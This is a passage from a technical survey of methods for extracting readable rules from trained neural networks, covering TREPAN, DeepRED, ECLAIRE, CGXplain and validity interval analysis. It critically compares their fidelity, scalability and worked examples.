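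The trees differ in how well they describe the networks, by much more than their fidelity scores suggest. The heart and voting trees repeat most of their networks' errors, so they probably reflect what those networks do. The promoter tree describes its network poorly. It repeated about 18 of the network's roughly 44 errors on 468 sequences. Its fidelity is only five percentage points above the level expected if the tree and the network made errors independently, and it matches the true labels more often (87.6%) than it matches the network.

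Craven's later experiments allowed larger trees, with up to 31 internal nodes, and used at least 10,000 inputs per test, but fidelity on promoters rose only to 89.1%. Craven attributes this to the promoter networks giving significant weight to many of their 57 inputs, which a small tree cannot reproduce.

Raw fidelity can also understate how well a tree imitates a network. Craven extracted a tree with five internal nodes from a network that predicted whether the dollar-mark exchange rate would rise or fall the next day. Fidelity was only about 80%, but the network was right on 61.6% of days and the tree on 60.6%, so if their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 52% of days. The tree's fidelity was 58% of the way from that level to perfect agreement, compared with 27% for the promoter tree.

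A fidelity score counts every disagreement equally, but a disagreement matters less when the network rated the two actions almost the same than when it rated one far better. Another of Craven's networks controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building and estimated the value of stopping and of continuing at each moment. A tree with four internal nodes chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time, and most of the disagreements came when the network's two estimates were almost equal.

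A tree with few internal nodes can still be hard to read. On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes, while C4.5's averaged 155. But a representative tree in Craven's thesis, with only two internal nodes, includes a test that requires at least 14 of 28 conditions to hold. Expressing that test with only "and" and "or" would mean listing about 40 million combinations of conditions.

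### Queries that never occur

TREPAN generates inputs by drawing each feature separately, which ignores the relationships between features. If two binary features always have the same value in real data and each is on half the time, they will differ in half of the generated inputs. With five such pairs, 97% of the generated inputs contain at least one combination that never occurs in real data.

Training does not ensure that a network gives sensible outputs for inputs unlike real cases, but TREPAN treats those outputs like any others. Tests that describe them use up the tree's limited size without improving the fidelity score, which is measured on real test cases.

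Craven measured the effect on telephone-line fault diagnosis, a task where many features are known to depend on each other. The model was an ensemble of 20 networks that voted on the answer. TREPAN's fidelity was 89.3% with generated inputs and above 95% when it used only the training data, relabelled by the ensemble.

The extra inputs clearly improved fidelity on other tasks, including heart disease, promoters and NETtalk, where the task is to work out the stress on a letter from the letters around it. The NETtalk result is surprising, because letters drawn one at a time rarely form English. The extra inputs made little difference for voting or for protein coding, which already had 20,000 examples.

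Craven also tried giving every possible value the same chance, regardless of how often it occurs. This lowered fidelity on the heart disease and NETtalk tasks, and dramatically so on the telephone task. TREPAN recalculates the marginal distributions further down the tree to capture some of the relationships between features, but this had almost no effect on any of the six tasks.

Unlabelled real data are a better source of queries, since the network supplies the labels. Craven points out that biologists have plenty of uncharacterised DNA and that a robot can record its sensor readings. Where such data are scarce, a statistical model that includes known relationships between features could generate more plausible inputs.

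Unrealistic inputs are useful for learning how a network will behave after a sensor fails or when an attacker chooses the input, because the rules must then hold outside the usual data. Craven considers it reasonable to sample evenly across the input space when the goal is equally high fidelity everywhere. A small tree can rarely achieve this, so the choice of queries determines where the tree will be wrong.

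### Parity and the limits of black-box learning

TREPAN chooses each test for its immediate gain, which makes some simple functions hard to learn. One example is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on. With two inputs, parity is XOR, the function that network A computes. Testing x1 alone leaves an equal mix of 0s and 1s in both branches, so the gain is zero, and the same is true of x2.

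M-of-N tests can help in this small case. The test "at least 1 of {x1, x2}" has a gain of 0.31, so the search can progress if it starts from x1 or x2. With three inputs, this fails because any two of them give no information about the answer. Every test on one or two inputs therefore has zero gain, and the hill climb has no basis for choosing among them. Irrelevant inputs cause the same problem even for XOR, because nothing directs the search to start from the two relevant ones.

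Craven did not see TREPAN stop too early in practice and suggests M-of-N tests make this less likely. He cites a 1996 proof by Kearns and Mansour that tree learners of this kind can reach any desired accuracy if some available test always does slightly better than guessing, but parity violates that condition. Bshouty's 1993 algorithm can use queries to learn any decision tree over binary inputs, but its running time depends on the size of the smallest exact tree. For parity of n inputs, a tree with single-input tests needs 2ⁿ leaves. Methods that use the hidden layers, such as DeepRED, can have an advantage on parity because the network may already have computed useful intermediate results.

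TREPAN does not consult those results at all. Compare network A with another network that also computes XOR:

h1 = step(x1 − x2 − 0.5)

h2 = step(x2 − x1 − 0.5)

y = step(h1 + h2 − 0.5)

Here h1 computes "x1 and not x2", h2 computes "x2 and not x1", and the output unit computes "h1 or h2". In network A, the output unit computed "h1 and not h2". The two networks answer every query identically, so a pedagogical method has no basis for giving them different rules. High fidelity from such a method is therefore no evidence of internal faithfulness. Craven notes that TREPAN could also describe a single hidden unit by using that unit's activation as the answer to each query, but this requires access to the network's interior.

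### From the 1999 verdict to NeuroRule

Because TREPAN treats the network as a black box, it can be used on networks that are already trained. Craven's review found that many earlier methods were of little use for this because they required special training, a particular architecture or hidden units that behave like switches. Craven believed that the exchange-rate and lift-control experiments were the first to extract rules from networks that other people had built for their own purposes.

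Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, judged that rule extraction had not had the impact it should have after nearly a decade of active research. They thought it still could if researchers addressed several commonly overlooked issues, and that the need for readable descriptions of complex models was growing.

Later methods still query the network but learn different kinds of rules. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks* (2022) presents a method that learns Horn rules, which join their conditions with "and" and have at most one conclusion. A computer can reason with such rules efficiently, which makes them easier to check. On liver cancer patient records with many missing values, the method ran twice as fast as a decision-tree learner that updates its tree as examples arrive.

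*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) replaces the tree learner with artificial evolution. The method starts with 100 rule sets and improves them over 200 generations by recombining pairs and randomly changing thresholds, conditions and whole rules. A condition can compare an input with a constant or another input, and can multiply an input or raise it to a power. Every rule whose conditions hold adds a weight to its class, and the rule set predicts the class with the highest total. A default rule covers inputs that match no other rule. Selection depends on how well the whole rule set performs, so, unlike in TREPAN's search, a condition need not be useful on its own.

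Kodavanti and colleagues measure a rule set's fitness by its fidelity to the network, which they call accuracy. Their results, however, compare the rules with the true labels and include no fidelity scores. The bounds from the previous section show what those scores could have been. In the table, the network was trained on the middle 80% of each data set. "Typical" test cases come from that range, and "extreme" ones have unusually high or low values. The figures are averages over ten runs.

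| Data set | Test cases | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity | Rule accuracy without original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Typical | 100.0% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| Breast cancer | Extreme | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8–85.0% | 86.7% |
| Heart disease | Typical | 88.8% | 90.0% | 78.8–98.8% | 83.5% |
| Heart disease | Extreme | 77.7% | 82.9% | 60.6–94.8% | 80.0% |
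| Diabetes | Typical | 74.9% | 72.0% | 46.9–97.1% | 69.1% |
| Diabetes | Extreme | 69.2% | 70.0% | 39.2–99.2% | 70.0% |

Fidelity can be determined only from the first row. The network made no errors there, so every error by the rules was also a disagreement with the network. The diabetes figures are consistent with almost any level of fidelity.

Kodavanti and colleagues emphasise that the rules were more accurate than the network on extreme cases, and suggest that the rules capture principles that hold beyond the training data. But on extreme breast cancer cases, the network was wrong 24.1% of the time and the rules 9.1%, so the rules repeated at most 38% of the network's errors. Zhou's dilemma arises here too, even though the method selects its rules for agreement with the network.

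In a second experiment, the evolutionary search also selected for rule sets with fewer conditions. On the breast cancer data, the average fell from 38.6 conditions to 1.5 with no loss of accuracy on typical cases, so one or two conditions were enough to match the network on 94.7% of them. However, those cases may have been easy, because malignant tumours tend to have extreme measurements. Most of the typical cases may therefore have been benign, and the default rule alone could then have matched many of the network's answers.

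The third experiment tested whether the method works when the original training data are unavailable, perhaps for privacy or commercial reasons. Kodavanti and colleagues generated as many random inputs as the original data set contained, keeping each feature within its range, and used the network to label them. Accuracy on typical cases fell by 2.0 points for breast cancer, 6.5 for heart disease and 2.9 for diabetes. They attribute the drop to regions where the network had seen little data and its outputs were unreliable, because the rules now had to match those outputs too. Craven's even sampling had run into the same problem thirty years earlier. Generating more inputs would be easy, since the network can label any number of them, but inputs generated the same way would still cover the same unrealistic regions.

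## Extracting rules layer by layer

Layer-by-layer methods automate the substitution done by hand for network A. Unlike TREPAN, they can build on intermediate results the network has already computed, such as "x1 or x2" and "x1 and x2".

### From CRED to DeepRED

In 2001, Sato and Tsukimoto published CRED, a method for networks with one hidden layer. CRED runs the training examples through the network and records the activation of every hidden unit. It then uses C4.5 to grow a decision tree that predicts the network's output from those activations. One path through the tree might give the rule "if h2 is above 0.5 and h1 is at most 0.6, then class 1".

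Each condition in that rule is a hidden predicate. CRED checks whether "h2 is above 0.5" is true for each training example and grows a second tree that predicts this from the original inputs. It does the same for "h1 is at most 0.6". CRED then replaces the two predicates with the rules from these trees, so the resulting rules use only inputs.

Most decompositional methods could handle only one hidden layer until Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, extended CRED to any number of them. DeepRED takes one class at a time and works backwards from the output:

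1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activations in every layer.
2. Grow a C4.5 tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer, and turn its paths into rules.
3. Collect every threshold condition in those rules, ignoring duplicates. For each one, grow a new tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds.
4. Repeat step 3 one layer further down until the conditions test the original inputs.
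5. Substitute the rules into one another, starting at the output. After each substitution, delete rules that can never apply, such as "x1 is below 0.1 and above 0.2", and redundant conditions, such as "x1 is above 0.4" in a rule that already requires x1 to be above 0.5.

An optional first step removes the least important inputs one at a time, as long as the network's accuracy does not fall by more than a chosen limit.

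DeepRED leaves out CRED's step of merging similar rules. When CRED merges two rules, it keeps the looser version of each condition they share and drops the other conditions, as González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) explain in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*. For example, the rules "a ≤ 0.3 and b > 4 and c > 2" and "a ≤ 0.2 and b > 3 and d > 2" become "a ≤ 0.3 and b > 3". The merged rule applies when a is 0.25 and b is 3.5, although neither original rule does. González and colleagues found this merging too aggressive in deep networks.

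### DeepRED on network A

Network A has a single hidden layer, so DeepRED needs only two rounds of trees. In the first round, C4.5 sees the four rows of hidden activations with the network's outputs. Tests on h1 and h2 have the same information gain, and either choice leads to the same rule for output 1:

IF h1 > 0.5 AND h2 ≤ 0.5 THEN y = 1

The second round needs one tree for each condition. If both trees test x1 first, they give these rules:

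- h1 > 0.5 holds if x1 = 1, or if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.
- h2 ≤ 0.5 holds if x1 = 0, or if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

Each condition now has two rules, so substitution produces four combinations.

| Rule for h1 > 0.5 | Rule for h2 ≤ 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | x1 = 0 | impossible, deleted |
| x1 = 1 | x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 |
| x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 |
| x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 | x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | impossible, deleted |

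The two surviving rules are the XOR formula that the earlier hand calculation gave.

DeepRED also handles the sigmoid version of network A, where a fixed threshold of 0.5 produced a wrong rule. That version outputs 0 for every input, so the first tree is a single leaf that always predicts 0. In general, C4.5 picks the thresholds that best separate the recorded activations.

None of these steps uses the network's weights. DeepRED treats the computation between two layers as a black box, much as a pedagogical method treats the whole network. It therefore builds its trees without evidence about hidden states that never occur in the training data, such as h2 on and h1 off.

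### Five networks, 141 runs

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five two-class tasks. One was to recognise the digit 1 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, and another was to recognise a letter from 16 measurements. Two tasks used artificial data, and the last was to compute the parity of eight inputs. They varied the tree settings, the share of training data and the amount of input pruning, and stopped any run that needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours.

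| Task | Units per layer | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 or not | 784-10-5-2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Letter | 16-40-30-26 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Artificial I | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial II | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| 8-bit parity | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 141 runs, 65 (46%) failed, 54 of them for lack of memory. Memory usually ran out during substitution, when the first two layers had many rules. The networks were very small, with at most 40 units in a hidden layer.

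In 8 of 13 cases, extraction succeeded only with input pruning, and DeepRED could not process the digit network without it. Pruning also made most rule sets much shorter, with no clear overall loss of fidelity. But a network that loses 5 percentage points of accuracy must change its answer on at least 5% of inputs, so after heavy pruning the rules can describe a network that behaves differently from the original. On the digit task, the 10% limit allowed too much pruning, and fidelity fell sharply.

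As a baseline, the researchers trained C4.5 directly on the inputs and the network's predictions. The first artificial task depends on comparisons between inputs, such as "x3 is above x4", which a tree of single-input tests can only approximate in many small steps. DeepRED's best result on this task had higher fidelity than the baseline and needed far fewer conditions. On the second artificial task, which is better suited to a decision tree, the baseline clearly outperformed DeepRED on both measures.

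More training data did not reliably help DeepRED either. Fidelity rose when the share of data used increased from 10% to 25%, but beyond that it often fell on the letter task and the second artificial task. Zilke and colleagues had expected the opposite and left the cause to future research.

### The parity result and its limits

DeepRED did best on parity. It used 150 of the 256 possible inputs to extract rules that matched the network on all 256. The C4.5 baseline never did better than chance on inputs it had not seen.

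The success depends on the network's structure. Its layers compute the parity of pairs of inputs, then combine the results in pairs, so each tree needs to see only the combinations that matter at its own stage. With four inputs, four examples can cover every stage:

| Input | Parity of x1, x2 | Parity of x3, x4 | Parity of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
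| 0110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four examples include all four combinations of x1 and x2, of x3 and x4, and of the two intermediate results. Zilke and colleagues describe four examples as the best case, and C4.5 would succeed with so few only by chance. For instance, if a hidden unit computes "x1 or x2", tests on x1, x2, x3 and x4 all have the same information gain on these examples, so C4.5 might split on x3 or x4, which are irrelevant.

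The 128 extracted rules, with eight conditions each, are hardly readable. No smaller set of such rules can express 8-bit parity, because changing any single input changes the answer. The rules between neighbouring layers were much simpler, but substituting them into one another removed that structure.

The comparison also put the baseline at a disadvantage. A pedagogical method could have queried the network on the other 106 input combinations, and Zilke and colleagues accept that C4.5 would succeed with all 256. Querying every combination becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since parity of 30 inputs would take about a billion queries.

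A more serious limitation is that Zilke and colleagues built the parity network by hand. González and colleagues trained fully connected networks with the same layer sizes and could not repeat the result. Most of the logic ended up between the inputs and the first hidden layer, where each rule depended on most of the inputs. Accuracy on unseen inputs never exceeded 50% and fell as the amount of training data grew.

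### Retraining a network to make extraction easier

González and colleagues therefore changed the networks before extracting rules. Their first technique removes one connection at a time and retrains the network after each removal. If accuracy does not recover to within 1% of its original level, the technique restores the connection. It starts with connections whose neighbours are still in place, so that no unit keeps links to most of the next layer.

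The second technique pushes activations towards the ends of their range, so that one threshold loses less information. The hidden units used the hyperbolic tangent, which gives values between −1 and 1. During retraining, each unit adds a penalty that depends on its average absolute activation a:

0.99 × ln(0.99/a) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/(1 − a))

The penalty is about 0.64 when a is 0.5 and 0.02 when a is 0.95. Training therefore favours units that are nearly always close to −1 or 1.

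The experiments used 20 networks that reproduced known logical formulas perfectly. Without retraining, DeepRED's rules were not significantly better than plain C4.5 on unseen inputs. After connection pruning, DeepRED's rules were significantly better when 10%, 25% or 50% of the inputs were available. With 25%, the pruned networks gave better rules than C4.5 on 16 of the 20 formulas. No variant extracted rules for parity that beat chance on unseen inputs.

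Pruning left fewer connections, so each remaining unit carried more information, and one threshold per unit was no longer enough to describe them. Rules restricted to a threshold of zero became much less accurate unless the researchers had also pushed the activations to their extreme values.

Retraining suits someone who is building a network and wants it to be readable. It is less useful to an auditor, because the extracted rules describe the retrained network rather than the one already in use.

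### Why substitution grows and errors spread

The memory failures happen because substitution multiplies rules. Suppose every rule has k conditions, and every condition expands into r rules one layer down. Substituting all k conditions turns one rule into rᵏ rules, each with up to k² conditions. Network A has k = 2 and r = 2, which gives the four combinations in the table above.

The next substitution has k² conditions to expand instead of k. With k and r still at 2, one rule becomes 4 rules, then 64, then 16,384, and about a billion after four layers. In practice, deleting impossible rules and redundant conditions keeps the number well below this, but the program first has to generate the combinations.

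Errors also build up across layers. Suppose the top tree matches the network on 99% of inputs and uses ten hidden predicates, and the rules for each predicate are also right on 99% of inputs. If none of the errors overlap, at least one of the eleven parts is wrong on 11% of inputs. Further layers add more parts that can fail. Many errors overlap or don't change the answer, so the actual loss is usually smaller. But DeepRED trains each tree on the network's activations, not on the output of the rules that will replace them, so the upper trees aren't trained to correct errors in the lower rules.

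### REM-D, ECLAIRE and CGXplain

REM-D, the method Shams and colleagues used on the breast cancer data, keeps DeepRED's design but replaces C4.5 with its faster successor, C5.0. It also saves memory by substituting each set of rules as soon as it is available. The number of rules can still grow exponentially.

ECLAIRE avoids the growth by substituting whole rules instead of single conditions. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's final answer directly from that layer's activations. It then marks the training examples that satisfy each rule's complete condition and learns rules that predict those marks from the original inputs. Finally, it combines the input rules from all the layers by voting.

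Each hidden-layer rule leads to one learning task, however many conditions it has. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved that the running time with C5.0 grows at most in proportion to dN³m, for d hidden layers, N training examples and up to m units per layer. Doubling the number of layers doubles this limit, and doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. The layers do not depend on each other, so a computer can process them in parallel.

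Network A illustrates a drawback of this shortcut. Its hidden layer gives one rule for output 1, "h1 and not h2", and two for output 0, "not h1" and "h1 and h2". Each condition for output 0 holds for only one input and is easy to learn. But "h1 and not h2" is true for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so learning it from the inputs is the original XOR problem. DeepRED avoids this problem by learning h1 and h2 separately. ECLAIRE can still describe network A with the two rules for output 0 if it defaults to 1 when no rule applies.

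ECLAIRE's final rules also do not describe how one hidden layer depends on the one before. ECLAIRE uses each layer as another view of the data for learning the network's answers.

CGXplain, which Hemker and colleagues developed from ECLAIRE, starts with a set of rules extracted by treating the network as a black box. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict where this set disagrees with the network. It then looks for the combinations of input conditions that best reproduce each of those rules, and adds them to the original set only if they raise fidelity.

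CGXplain learns rules by column generation, a technique from linear programming. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum within limits on other weighted sums. Here it chooses rules that make few errors, with a penalty for each extra rule and condition. There are too many possible rules to list, so the program starts with a few candidates. Solving a second optimisation problem finds a new rule that would improve the current solution, and the two steps alternate until there is no such rule. The search doesn't fix one test at a time, as a tree learner does.

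### Results on XOR and MAGIC

The evaluations of ECLAIRE and CGXplain share two tasks, XOR and MAGIC. XOR has 1,000 examples, each with ten random values between 0 and 1, and the answer depends only on the first two values, rounded to 0 or 1. MAGIC has 19,020 simulated telescope recordings, and the task is to tell gamma rays from background radiation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported the first four rows of the table, and Hemker and colleagues reported the rest.

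| Method | Information used | XOR fidelity | XOR rules | MAGIC fidelity | MAGIC rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | Black box | 53.0% | 1 | 85.4% | 58 |
| DeepRED with C5.0 | Hidden layers | 88.1% | 9,150 | 81.0% | 5,143 |
| REM-D | Hidden layers | 88.2% | 3,337 | 81.1% | 3,617 |
| ECLAIRE | Hidden layers | 91.4% | 87 | 87.4% | 396 |
| RIPPER | Black box | 53.5% | 7 | 91.9% | 152 |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | Black box | 91.3% | 9 | 84.6% | 6 |
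| CGXplain, first stage only | Black box | 92.4% | 4 | 90.4% | 5 |
| CGXplain, complete | Hidden layers | 92.4% | 4 | 91.5% | 7 |

ECLAIRE is a clear improvement on DeepRED and REM-D. It took about 4 seconds on XOR, compared with 391 for DeepRED and 116 for REM-D. Its rules rarely tested the eight irrelevant inputs, while many of the older methods' rules did. The rule counts for DeepRED and REM-D also varied enormously between test rounds, so the averages in the table are only a rough guide.

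The case for using hidden layers is weaker. On XOR, C5.0 fails as a black-box method, but Bayesian Rule Sets and the first stage of CGXplain do as well as ECLAIRE or better without access to the hidden layers. C5.0 therefore fails because of how a tree learner picks its tests, not because it lacks internal information. On MAGIC, the black-box learner RIPPER has the highest fidelity, although it uses many more rules than CGXplain. Hemker and colleagues found that the hidden layers added between 0 and 1.3 percentage points of fidelity on their five tasks, with the largest gain on the credit-risk data, where the network was least accurate.

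The results on MAGIC give another reason for caution. The network in the ECLAIRE experiments was 86.3% accurate, and the accuracy of the rules ranged from 78.6% for REM-D to 84.6% for ECLAIRE. Under the earlier fidelity-accuracy formula, these figures and the fidelity scores imply that DeepRED, REM-D, ECLAIRE and black-box C5.0 all reproduced between 58% and 60% of the network's errors. So ECLAIRE's higher fidelity came almost entirely from inputs that the network classified correctly.

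Small differences between the ECLAIRE and CGXplain rows mean little. Hemker and colleagues' fidelity scores for ECLAIRE exactly match the published ones on all four tasks the papers share, which suggests that the two methods described different trained networks. Hemker and colleagues also state that ECLAIRE needed over 100 times as many rules as CGXplain on MAGIC, but their own figures, 392 and 7.4, give a ratio of 53. The ratio for conditions is about 130, but that is also doubtful because they list 11.6 conditions for both versions of CGXplain, even though the complete version adds rules and so must add conditions.

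Tasks with many classes are harder still. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a network to recognise all 26 letters with 95% accuracy. ECLAIRE's fidelity was 55.7%, below black-box C5.0's 60.3%, while DeepRED and REM-D reached about 4%, close to random guessing. With 26 classes, few training examples satisfy any one hidden-layer rule, and tree learners do badly when one label is so rare. Adding the original inputs as an extra "layer" raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 64.7%.

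### Keeping the layers instead of substituting them

Another way to avoid the growth in rules is to skip substitution. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) extracts rules for each layer with C5.0, much as DeepRED does, but leaves them as a layered logic program. The program uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds the sets of facts that are consistent with the rules. According to Trieu and Son, the program grows in proportion to the size of the network.

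Their small example is an XOR network with four units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The whole program has six rules. In words:

- The output is 0 if unit 0 of layer 2 is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
- Unit 0 of layer 2 is at most −0.372 if unit 1 of layer 1 is at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- Unit 1 of layer 1 is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 if both are 1.

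A reader can follow the chain from inputs to output and see which units the program uses. One threshold per unit can be too few. In this network, low and high activations of the same unit both lead to output 0, and a middle value leads to output 1.

On the ten-value XOR benchmark, the best program was 94% accurate and its network 96.3%. On a version where three values determine the answer, the program was 83.4% accurate and the network 91.9%. Trieu and Son use "fidelity" to mean a comparison of these accuracies, not how often the program and network agree on individual inputs. By the bounds given earlier, that agreement could be from 90.3% to 97.7% on the first task and from 75.3% to 91.5% on the second.

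The programs suggested that only a few of the 128 hidden units mattered on the harder task, so Trieu and Son trained a new network with 10 units, and it was just as accurate. This shows that the task needs few units, but it doesn't prove that the programs had found the units the original network relied on, since the researchers did not switch any of them off.

They concede that a program for a larger network may be hard to read. *Bern2Edge*, a method from August 2026, aims for compact rules. It takes candidate rules from the shape of activation functions that the network learns during training, instead of growing trees.

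### How simple can the rules for one layer be?

All these methods assume that short, accurate rules connect one layer to the next. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested this assumption in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) by measuring how much more accurate a hidden unit's rule becomes as the rule gets more complicated.

One layer-by-layer method uses M-of-N rules, which entered the field with KBANN, an early system that built networks from existing rules. The method first picks the threshold for the unit being explained that gives the most information about the network's output. It then picks a threshold for each unit in the layer below, and reverses the condition if the connecting weight is negative. It ranks these conditions by the size of their weights and tries every rule of the form "at least M of the first N conditions hold". With n incoming connections,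 this takes about n² trials instead of an exponential number.

The chosen rule has the lowest value of

L = E + βC

where E is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, C is the rule's complexity and β sets the penalty for complexity. To calculate C, they write the rule out using only "and" and "or". There are "N choose M" combinations of M conditions, so the length is M times that number. C is the logarithm of the length, divided by the logarithm of the greatest length possible for that number of inputs. It runs from 0 for a single condition to 1 for the longest rule.

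One of their examples is a unit that takes a patch of 25 pixels as input. A "5 of 13" rule, with a complexity of 0.49, described it best. A "3 of 4" rule had a complexity of only 0.14 but made 1.7 times as many errors as the "5 of 13" rule, and a single condition made about five times as many.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez checked the search on small networks against CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists within set limits. The M-of-N rules were about 0.7 to 3 percentage points less accurate than CORELS rules of similar complexity. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden units.

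The main experiment used three image networks trained on MNIST. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and a final softmax layer, which turns its inputs into a probability for each digit. For every layer, the researchers took the input values from the network itself instead of from the rules for the layers below, so each result measures one layer alone, without errors carried up from earlier layers.

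In the two networks with ordinary training, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate, with an average complexity of 0.087 and an error of about 1.3%. The 128-unit layer was the worst, and even its most complex rules left substantial errors. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think many of its inputs are individually too weak to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. The hyperbolic tangent gave simpler rules than the ReLU, probably because its activations level off at both ends.

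The third network learned its first three layers as an autoencoder, by reconstructing images without labels. Its hidden layers were easier to describe on the whole, but no rules of any complexity described its final layer accurately. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists autoencoders among the successes. Even the final layer is not always easy to describe, then, and how a network learned its representation seems to matter as much as the layer's position.

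The good results for final layers held on two further image datasets.

| Dataset | Complexity without penalty | Accuracy | Complexity with β = 0.1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti (faces) | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

Accuracy here means how often a rule agrees with the network's unit. The scores look better than they are because each rule covers only one class. With ten equally common digits, a rule that never applies would be right about 90% of the time. An error of 1.3% is still far below that rule's error of about 10%.

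These experiments make it unlikely that compact M-of-N rules with one threshold per unit can describe such networks from end to end, because the rules would have to work at every layer. They do not rule out other rules. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, argues that a symbolic system can represent almost any practical network to any desired accuracy, and that the obstacle is size. Odense and d'Avila Garcez also leave open whether a better search would succeed, because ranking conditions by weight can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated.

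The choice of hidden predicates may matter more than the search. The XOR network in xDNN(ASP) needed two thresholds for one unit. If a network spreads a feature over many units, a predicate that combines those units might give a short rule where predicates on single units cannot. The experiments did not test multiple thresholds per unit or predicates that combine units, and they covered only small image networks.

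Odense suggests using rules only where they work. A rule for the final layer can have as few as three conditions, each on a hidden unit, and a separate method can highlight the parts of an image that activate each unit. This avoids the growth in rules and the build-up of errors through the lower layers. But the highlighted areas can differ between images, so a reader still has to work out what, if anything, each unit stands for.

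## Rules that are proved to match the network

Layer-by-layer methods learn their rules from examples, so a rule that matches the network on every example may still fail on an untested input. A proof covers every input that meets the rule's condition. Craven and Shavlik's 1994 subset queries required this guarantee, which is easy to give only for networks without hidden units.

### Validity interval analysis

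Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, showed how to prove rules for networks with hidden layers. The method, validity interval analysis, gives every unit an interval in which its activation must lie. To test a rule, Thrun assumes that some input breaks it, then narrows the intervals as far as the weights allow. If an interval becomes empty, no such input exists and the rule is proved.

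A single sigmoid unit is enough to show the argument:

y = σ(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 6)

The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the unit assigns class 1 when y is above 0.5. The rule to prove is "if x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0.8, then class 1".

1. Suppose an input breaks the rule. Then x₁ and x₂ are between 0.8 and 1, but y is between 0 and 0.5.
2. The sigmoid is at most 0.5 only when its sum is at most 0, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.5.
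3. Since x₁ is at least 0.8, x₂ is at most 0.7.
4. But x₂ is at least 0.8, so its interval is empty and the rule holds.

The rule "if x₁ is at least 0.7, then class 1" fails this test. The same steps show only that any counterexample must have x₂ at most 0.8, which is not a contradiction, and (0.7, 0) is a counterexample. However, those steps prove the narrower rule "if x₁ is at least 0.7 and x₂ is above 0.8, then class 1".

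In a larger network, the method works on two neighbouring layers at a time. It converts the interval for each unit's activation into an interval for the unit's weighted sum, as step 2 does. All the conditions on the two layers are then linear, so linear programming can find the lowest and highest values that each unit can still take. The forward phase tightens the intervals of the later layer, and the backward phase tightens those of the earlier one. The method repeats both phases across the network, and the intervals can only shrink or stay the same.

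Because the method treats the layers separately, it can fail to prove true rules. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and three hidden ReLU units compute x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The output is the first plus the second minus the third, which is always 0, so the rule "the output is below 0.5" is true. The method cannot prove it because the intervals give only the range of each unit, not which values can occur together. Hidden values of 1, 1 and 1.5 all fall within their ranges and would give an output of 0.5, although the network can never produce that combination. A failed proof therefore doesn't show whether the rule is true or false.

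The method also needs candidate rules to test. Thrun's experiments started from a rule covering a single input, which is trivially correct, and widened its intervals a little at a time as long as the proof succeeded. The opposite approach starts with the rule "everything is in class 1" and splits any rule it cannot prove. Candidates can also come from a decision tree trained on the same data.

### The robot arm

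Thrun tested the method on a network that had learned to compute the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's five joint angles. The arm stood on a table, so a set of angles was "safe" if the tip stayed above the table and "unsafe" otherwise. One starting position set an upper and a lower limit for each of the five joints. The method removed eight of these ten limits, which left the rule "if joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 is at most 27.3°, then safe". This rule covers 17.1% of all possible positions.

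Later rules covered much less.

| Rules extracted | Input space covered | Average covered per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% | 9.79% |
| 100 | 47.8% | 2.59% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% | 1.20% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 0.335% |

The first ten rules would cover 98% of the space if they did not overlap, so they overlap a great deal. After that, the main obstacle is the curved boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Each rule describes a box, so no finite number of rules can fill the space up to a curve completely. Each of the 10,000 rules is correct wherever it applies, but 15.6% of positions have no rule. Most of these are probably near the boundary, where an operator most needs an answer.

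Thrun also extracted compact rules from networks trained on the MONK's problems, a set of small artificial benchmarks. But Thrun questioned whether any technique could turn arbitrary networks into accurate and compact rule sets, and suggested that "neural networks are their own best description".

### How hard proofs are in general

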